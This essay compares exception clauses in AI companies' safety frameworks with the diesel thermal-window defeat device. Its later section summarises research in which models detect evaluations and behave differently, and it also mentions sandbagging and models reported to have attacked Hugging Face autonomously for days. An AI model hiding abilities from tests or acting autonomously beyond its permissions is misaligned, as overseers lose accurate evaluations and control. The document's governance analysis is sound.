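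Anthropic calls its policy a living document, and a framework that nobody could amend would soon be out of date. The question is how much of a burden a change should place on the company that makes it. Under SB 53, a developer that materially changes its framework has to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. Signatories of the EU code have to give the AI Office the updated framework within five business days. Neither rule stops a company from weakening its commitments once it has explained itself. Version 3.1 is the only version of its framework that Google published without a press release.

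Some frameworks also use weaker wording for certain promises. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of planned improvements, contains public goals that are "not hard commitments". The company promises only to "strive to avoid" lowering a goal on the grounds that it can't meet it. It also promises either to keep to the safeguards in its Risk Reports or to report noteworthy deviations. These phrases work as exceptions, but they set no conditions for when the company can use them.

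### Why developers want exceptions

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do together. If one company pauses development to build safeguards while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. The careful company also loses its influence and its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told Time magazine that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

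In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable" because, in his view, authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first and the technology will bring great benefits. He also believes that companies can build AI safely, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He argues that a leading company can encourage better practices at other companies, since recruits and customers reward such practices, but concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

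Another reason for softer rules is that strict ones can discourage honest testing. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to design the original policy, said that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". If crossing a threshold forces a ruinous pause, the people who assess the model have a strong motive to find that it has not crossed. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure. A softer rule lets a company admit a model is dangerous without stopping work, which should make its reports more candid, but the admission then has less effect.

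GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, accepts part of this reasoning in its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it will not follow, but it worries that other developers will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a commenter objected that Anthropic employees had told him the original policy was an explicit commitment he should hold the company to. People may have accepted jobs at Anthropic, or supported it, partly because of that promise.

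The competitive argument against pausing is strongest when a careless rival is close behind and the pause would last long enough for it to take the lead. Anthropic concedes this by promising to delay when it is clearly ahead. The argument is weaker for a short pause. Anthropic has since slowed its development by six weeks, until January, and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress, according to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA*. OpenAI also paused some training in August. Both companies evidently thought a delay of some weeks was acceptable, even though their competitors had not agreed to one.

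Every developer can also make this argument, pointing to the others as the reason it can't stop, and each may sincerely consider itself the most careful. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because the investors who pay for expensive training runs would not tolerate limits on returns. Anthropic would prefer that outside bodies govern all the leading developers and judge whether their safety arguments are good enough. That would remove much of the competitive reason for the exceptions if the same rules also bound foreign rivals.

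Anthropic may soon have to apply its own clauses. In an updated stock-market filing in early November 2026, the company said it had not found any current model to be over its threshold for sharply accelerated progress but might soon reach it, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. It was also considering another policy update to preserve human control over the development of its models. On 19 November, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of the policy.

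## How AI exception clauses could be stretched as the diesel one was

Carmakers widened the engine-protection exception in six steps. They decided for themselves that it applied, counted slow wear as damage, treated cost as a reason the exception was needed, and used it in ordinary weather. When buyers sued, companies answered that every competitor did the same and that the KBA had accepted it. The table matches each step with the closest example from AI developers' commitments.

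| Step in the diesel case | Closest AI example | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| The company decides that the exception applies | OpenAI decides when its framework requires a safeguard | Good |
| "Damage" comes to include wear | Google decides what counts as a "material" improvement | Good |
| Cost counts as need | Developers cite the dangers of falling behind | Partial |
| The exception covers ordinary conditions | Competitor clauses when rivals release models often | Good if enough rivals are careless |
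| Common practice becomes a defence | A rival's conduct triggers the clause | Closer than in the diesel case |
| The regulator goes along | Authorities have taken no known action | Weak |

### Who decides that the exception applies

A carmaker chose its thermal window during calibration and usually had to defend it only years later. OpenAI had similar freedom with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026 and the first it treated as "High" in cybersecurity. For models at that level, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against misalignment when the company uses them internally on a large scale. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had not put these safeguards in place and had therefore broken California's SB 53, which obliges the company to follow its own framework. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it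 violated California's new AI safety law*).

In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, OpenAI had already called the framework's wording "ambiguous". It wrote that the safeguards were meant to be necessary only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability, but it admitted that it had no robust test for it and relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks.

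The framework gives this reading some support. Its table lists risks in one column and safeguards in another, and the words about autonomy are in the risk column. A safeguard could reasonably apply only where the risk it addresses exists. But the safeguards column states the requirement without conditions, and Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode did not find the text ambiguous.

The framework also allows OpenAI to claim in a Safeguards Report that a model lacks autonomy. The report sets out the evidence that the company has reduced a risk far enough, but OpenAI's reading turns the claim into a reason not to produce the report at all. The English High Court's ruling had a similar effect for carmakers, because Cockerill considered their engineering reasons while deciding whether a defeat device existed, before they had to prove anything.

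OpenAI also treated two uncertainties differently. It classed the model as High because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level, but for autonomy it relied on the absence of evidence. If it had been as cautious about autonomy, it would have needed the safeguards. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't show the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the benchmarks for long tasks. OpenAI's spokesperson answered that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the judgement. This group both reviews safeguards and settles doubts about which models the framework covers.

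OpenAI monitored its internal use of the model, but not in real time. It conceded that this monitoring would not have been adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal risks, so the dispute had practical consequences. Gallagher points out that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a model is released. California's attorney general would not say whether his office was investigating.

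### Vague words and a clear number

AI frameworks depend on words that can be stretched as easily as "damage". OpenAI promises safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A critic objects in the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance, so the text "isn't much of a commitment".

Google's promise of new evaluations after a "material increase in performance" led to a dispute in February 2026. On 12 February it released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini model spends more computing on each answer. The new version scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations, a spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing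 evaluations applied. Google later added that it had carried out further evaluations and that these had confirmed the model was safe to launch.

A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. The Midas Project inferred that Deep Think had already been running on this newer model. The timing makes that plausible but does not prove it. The comparison of scores also exaggerates the improvement, because Deep Think's extra computing raises its score whichever model it runs on. A fairer comparison would be with the previous version of Deep Think. Still, Google's promise concerns performance, so a large enough gain should trigger new evaluations even if the underlying model is the same. Similarly, a carmaker could have changed a car's emissions by changing its software while keeping the same engine.

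xAI's 50 per cent limit on lying in the MASK test was harder to stretch. One week after publishing it, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 per cent. The company's defence was that the limit did not cover coding models, but as Gallagher describes the framework, it had no such exception. She argues that the danger may be greater in a coding model, which acts on its own more than a chatbot does. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 per cent, just inside the limit.

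The numerical limit did not stop xAI, but anyone who read the published score could see the conflict. A score of 49 per cent is harder to interpret, because xAI may have made the model more honest in general or trained it until it passed. Nissan's 17 °C threshold raised a similar question, since it matched the coldest intake air in the official test.

OpenAI's definition of its highest cybersecurity level, "Critical", combines precise conditions with vague ones. A model reaches this level if it can, without human intervention, find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. According to Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, several experts thought the models that attacked Hugging Face in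 July 2026 had met this definition. OpenAI did not directly answer whether they had, and said it was reviewing the incident.

Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, agreed with the experts but saw how OpenAI could disagree, since "all severity levels" might require flaws that give control of a computer's operating system. This defence would not be enough, because the alternative condition does not mention severity, so OpenAI would also have to argue that Hugging Face was not a well-defended target or that the attack was not new. Five weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first model it had placed at the Critical level, which means it had not placed GPT-5.6 Sol there, although Sol was one of the two models in the attack.

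The attack is also relevant to the February dispute. The models reportedly worked on their own for days, which is hard to reconcile with a lack of long-range autonomy. Even on OpenAI's narrower reading, the misalignment safeguards should have applied by then, and Johnston asked where they were.

### Cost and the fear of falling behind

The EU court ruled that cost cannot make a defeat device necessary. AI developers' frameworks rarely mention cost as a reason for lowering safeguards. They refer to competitors instead, and Anthropic argues that a pause would let careless companies set the pace. That argument is about public safety, which makes it better than a carmaker's complaint about expense.

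But if Anthropic lost the lead, it would also lose customers and investors. An outsider can't tell which concern decided a particular case, because both lead to the same choice. Carmakers' motives overlapped just as conveniently, since turning EGR down protected the valve and also saved fuel.

Companies' achievements are better evidence than their motives, as Peugeot-Citroën's wide EGR range was in the diesel cases. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models, to its competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. This suspension and Anthropic's six-week delay make it hard to claim that a developer can never pause alone, though neither case shows that a company could survive a year-long pause.

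### How often a competitor clause would be open

The EU court would not allow a defeat device that operates for most of the year in normal driving. A competitor clause can be tested the same way, by asking how much of the time its trigger would be met.

A rival's release of a high-risk model without comparable safeguards triggers OpenAI's clause. Suppose that rivals release a high-risk model every *T* weeks on average, that a share *p* of these releases lack comparable safeguards, and that each release without them keeps the clause open for *D* weeks. If the releases without comparable safeguards come at random times, the clause is open for a share 1 − e^(−*pD*/*T*) of the time. The table uses *T* = 4.

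| Share of releases without comparable safeguards | Open for 4 weeks each | Open for 13 weeks each | Open for 26 weeks each | Open for 52 weeks each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10% | 28% | 48% | 73% |
| 1 in 4 | 22% | 56% | 80% | 96% |
| 1 in 2 | 39% | 80% | 96% | Over 99% |

If one release in four is careless, the clause is open more than half the time once each careless release keeps it open for about eleven weeks. If only one in ten is careless, each must keep it open for about 28 weeks. These figures assume four weeks between releases, which is not extreme. In February 2026, OpenAI and Google alone made three notable releases in about two weeks, though not all of these would necessarily meet the clause's capability threshold.

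The most important gap in OpenAI's clause is that it does not limit how long a release counts. If a company publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies, so the extra danger remains for as long as people use the model. Taken literally, the clause could apply permanently after one careless release.

Anthropic's policy works the other way round, in that its promise to delay applies only if, roughly, no rival is both close behind and unable to make a strong safety argument. To use invented numbers, if four rivals each had an independent one-in-five chance of being in that position, the promise would apply with a probability of 0.8⁴, or 41 per cent. Anthropic also needs strong evidence about all four, which lowers the figure further. The promise becomes less likely to apply as the number of rivals grows.

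A thermal window cut exhaust gas recirculation (EGR) automatically whenever the air was cold. Even when OpenAI's clause is available, safeguards are not lowered until OpenAI decides to use it, and OpenAI has to announce that it has done so. An outsider could therefore at least count how often OpenAI uses the clause.

OpenAI may be able to take rivals into account without using the clause, however. Under the framework, when the Safety Advisory Group judges whether ordinary safeguards are sufficient, it is supposed to consider the "baseline risk from other deployments", including other companies' models. A rival's careless release could therefore make a weaker safeguard look sufficient, and this part of the framework does not require an announcement, as the competitor clause does. OpenAI could answer that the competitor clause is the more specific rule and governs any real reduction in safeguards.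 The framework would be safer if this were explicit.

### Common practice and the regulator

Auto Krainer, the dealer in the Caddy case, argued that every maker of Euro 5 diesels used a thermal window. The EU court did not accept common practice as a justification. A competitor clause in an AI safety commitment, however, makes other companies' practice the condition for the exception, so a company that points to a careless rival is applying the clause as written.

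This creates a problem if several developers adopt such clauses. OpenAI only has to stay more protective than the rival that triggered the clause, and a second company with the same clause would have to do no more. Both could end up only slightly better than the worst developer in the industry. The condition about overall risk may prevent this if companies consider their combined effect. If each looks only at its own model, each can conclude that it adds little risk.

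AI has no close counterpart yet to the diesel regulator's acceptance of thermal windows. No authority approves AI models in advance as the KBA approved cars, so a developer cannot use an approval as its excuse. SB 53 took effect only in January 2026, and a few months without public enforcement don't show that officials accept the companies' readings. The federal government has been more favorable to developers. In March 2026 the White House recommended overriding state AI laws without proposing federal requirements for safety frameworks or independent checks, according to Gallagher. Such a law would end state enforcement before anyone knew how strict it would be.

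### AI models that behave differently in tests

The phrase "defeat device" already has another use in AI research. Emilio Ferrara's *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026) applies it to systems that detect an evaluation, change their behaviour without disclosing it, and produce different results in the evaluation than in ordinary use. A model that hides a dangerous ability during safety tests meets this definition, but a filter that openly refuses a suspicious request does not.

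An exception clause does not meet Ferrara's definition either, because it detects nothing. It is a public sentence that a company decides to use, and readers can object to it before then. Ferrara's definition is closest to Volkswagen's test recognition and to Cockerill's narrow reading of the law. Under the EU court's wider reading, a device that only senses temperature can qualify as a defeat device.

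One of Ferrara's examples has elements of both problems, with a gap between test and release and a disagreement about how to read a rule. In April 2025 Meta submitted an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to LMArena, a public ranking, where it briefly came second. Meta released a different version to the public. LMArena responded that Meta's interpretation of its submission policy had not matched its expectations, and it revised the policy.

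Ferrara also argues that a model can learn to recognise tests during training without anyone intending it, whereas a company always chooses to use an exception clause. In a small study of eight models with public weights, Ferrara found that all of them could detect evaluations at rates well above chance. The resulting changes in behaviour varied a good deal. The models flattered the user more or altered their tone, for example, but did not openly discriminate between demographic groups.

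The EU code's exception for models similar to an earlier one depends on benchmark scores. If the new model has learned to underperform in tests, the developer could wrongly rely on this exception in good faith. OpenAI's framework proposes responding to deliberate underperformance with either better testing methods or a cautious estimate of the model's hidden ability. An exception that depends on a test result needs a similar precaution.

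### Where the comparison fails

Most AI commitments are voluntary, and the companies that make them can change them. Carmakers could not rewrite Article 5(2), so they stretched its wording. Anthropic did not need to stretch its promise to stop because it could remove it, which it did in February 2026. It published the change and its reasons, and critics could respond. That is more honest than pretending a thermal window at 15 °C protects an engine, even if the public ends up with less protection.

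Companies are still tempted to stretch an exception when they want to release a model before changing their rules. Calvin complained that OpenAI had neither admitted departing from its plan nor updated the plan before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI promised to clarify the wording in a later version. In the framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level. It announced the rewrite two weeks before it placed Astra at that level, and Axios reports that most of the document dates to 2023.

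OpenAI published a separate document for regulators in May 2026, and OpenAI (2026) describes its Preparedness Framework as including practices beyond current legal requirements. A dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex might therefore now concern only a voluntary promise.

AI also lacks an agreed test and an agreed idea of normal conditions. Critics of thermal windows could compare results from a shared laboratory test with emissions on the road, measured in the same unit, and check weather records. For AI, even the measure of capability is disputed. In December 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed setting common thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. According to InfoCom's summary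 of TechCrunch's reporting, outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published figures because they come from its internal code.

The harms differ too. Excess NOx damages health a little every day, and researchers can estimate the total. OpenAI's framework concerns "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A competitor clause that applies for a single week could matter more than one that applies all year. The "most of the year" test is a good way to tell whether an exception has replaced the rule, but it is little help in judging how dangerous the exception is.

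Finally, carmakers could reduce pollution without making their competitors' cars dirtier. An AI developer that holds back may be overtaken by a less careful one, which gives the competitor clause a justification that the thermal window never had. This risk also explains why companies ask for common rules. In its proposal of December 2026, OpenAI argues that shared standards would let developers continue without penalising the careful ones. Carmakers made a similar argument to the French panel in 2016. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the standards.

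### Rules for drafting an exception

The courts interpreted existing legislation. Companies and legislators who write AI commitments can include similar tests from the start, which avoids some of the objections Cockerill raised in England.

Before a company relies on an exception, it should have to declare the exception and explain how it interprets it. The American rules for car emissions already work this way. OpenAI published its interpretation of the autonomy condition together with GPT-5.3-Codex, so nobody outside the company could challenge it before the release. Cockerill's reasoning is not an argument against such a duty, although her court kept some engineering documents confidential. A developer could likewise protect sensitive details by sending them only to the regulator.

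The company should also have to prove that the exception applies, as both the EU court and Cockerill require of carmakers. This matters most when nobody can measure the relevant fact. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to apply the safeguards because it lacked a robust test for long-range autonomy. The company has since moved in this direction. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It treats full safety cases, the detailed arguments that aviation and nuclear power rely on, as an aspiration. No company can prove with certainty that a model lacks an ability, so the rule also has to state how much evidence is enough.

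The danger that justifies an exception should be immediate and specific, as both courts required of carmakers. A competitor clause should therefore require a named, existing system that lacks comparable safeguards, not just a general belief that the race is close. OpenAI's requirement to confirm the rival's conduct comes near this standard, while Anthropic can end a delay because it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Developers can object that a rival becomes hard to catch long before it releases anything. The carmakers made a similar argument about deposits, but it is stronger here because a lost lead may be permanent, whereas a valve can be cleaned. A drafter could meet the objection by allowing a short exception when a rival is about to release, provided the company shows its evidence to an outside body.

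A company should not be able to use the exception if a reasonable alternative would avoid the danger, such as releasing the model only to vetted users or delaying it for a few weeks. Cockerill considered the EU court's version of this test too strict, so a workable rule would count only alternatives that comparable developers already use. Anthropic's promise to try to match a rival's much better safeguard is a first step toward such a rule.

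An exception should expire. Cockerill did not have to follow the EU court's "most of the year" limit, which the regulation does not state. A drafter can write such a limit into the exception and count it in calendar days to avoid disputes over average temperatures. For instance, an exception might lapse after 60 days unless the company presents new evidence, and if it has been open for more than 180 days in a year, the company would have to withdraw the commitment or change it publicly. If rivals are careless for most of the year, the lower safeguard has become the real commitment, and the public should know that, even if the rule punishes a careful company for its rivals' conduct.

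Someone outside the company should settle disputes about the exception. Gallagher suggests a model from financial auditing, in which an expert non-profit body writes the accounting standards and a federal regulator oversees it. She also describes a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark that the government set goals and license competing private bodies to develop the methods for reaching them. With competing bodies, AI developers could choose the most lenient evaluator, much as carmakers could choose their type-approval authority. The government would have to prevent this, perhaps by assigning evaluators itself.

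An outside judge can apply the company's own text even if the technology changes too fast for policymakers to set the standards, as Dean Ball argues in a quote Gallagher includes from the other side. The judge should be able to give rulings in advance, because Cockerill's objection that carmakers had to be able to tell what the law forbade applies to AI companies too. In February 2026, such a judge could have told OpenAI, before it released GPT-5.3-Codex, whether the misalignment safeguards depended on long-range autonomy.
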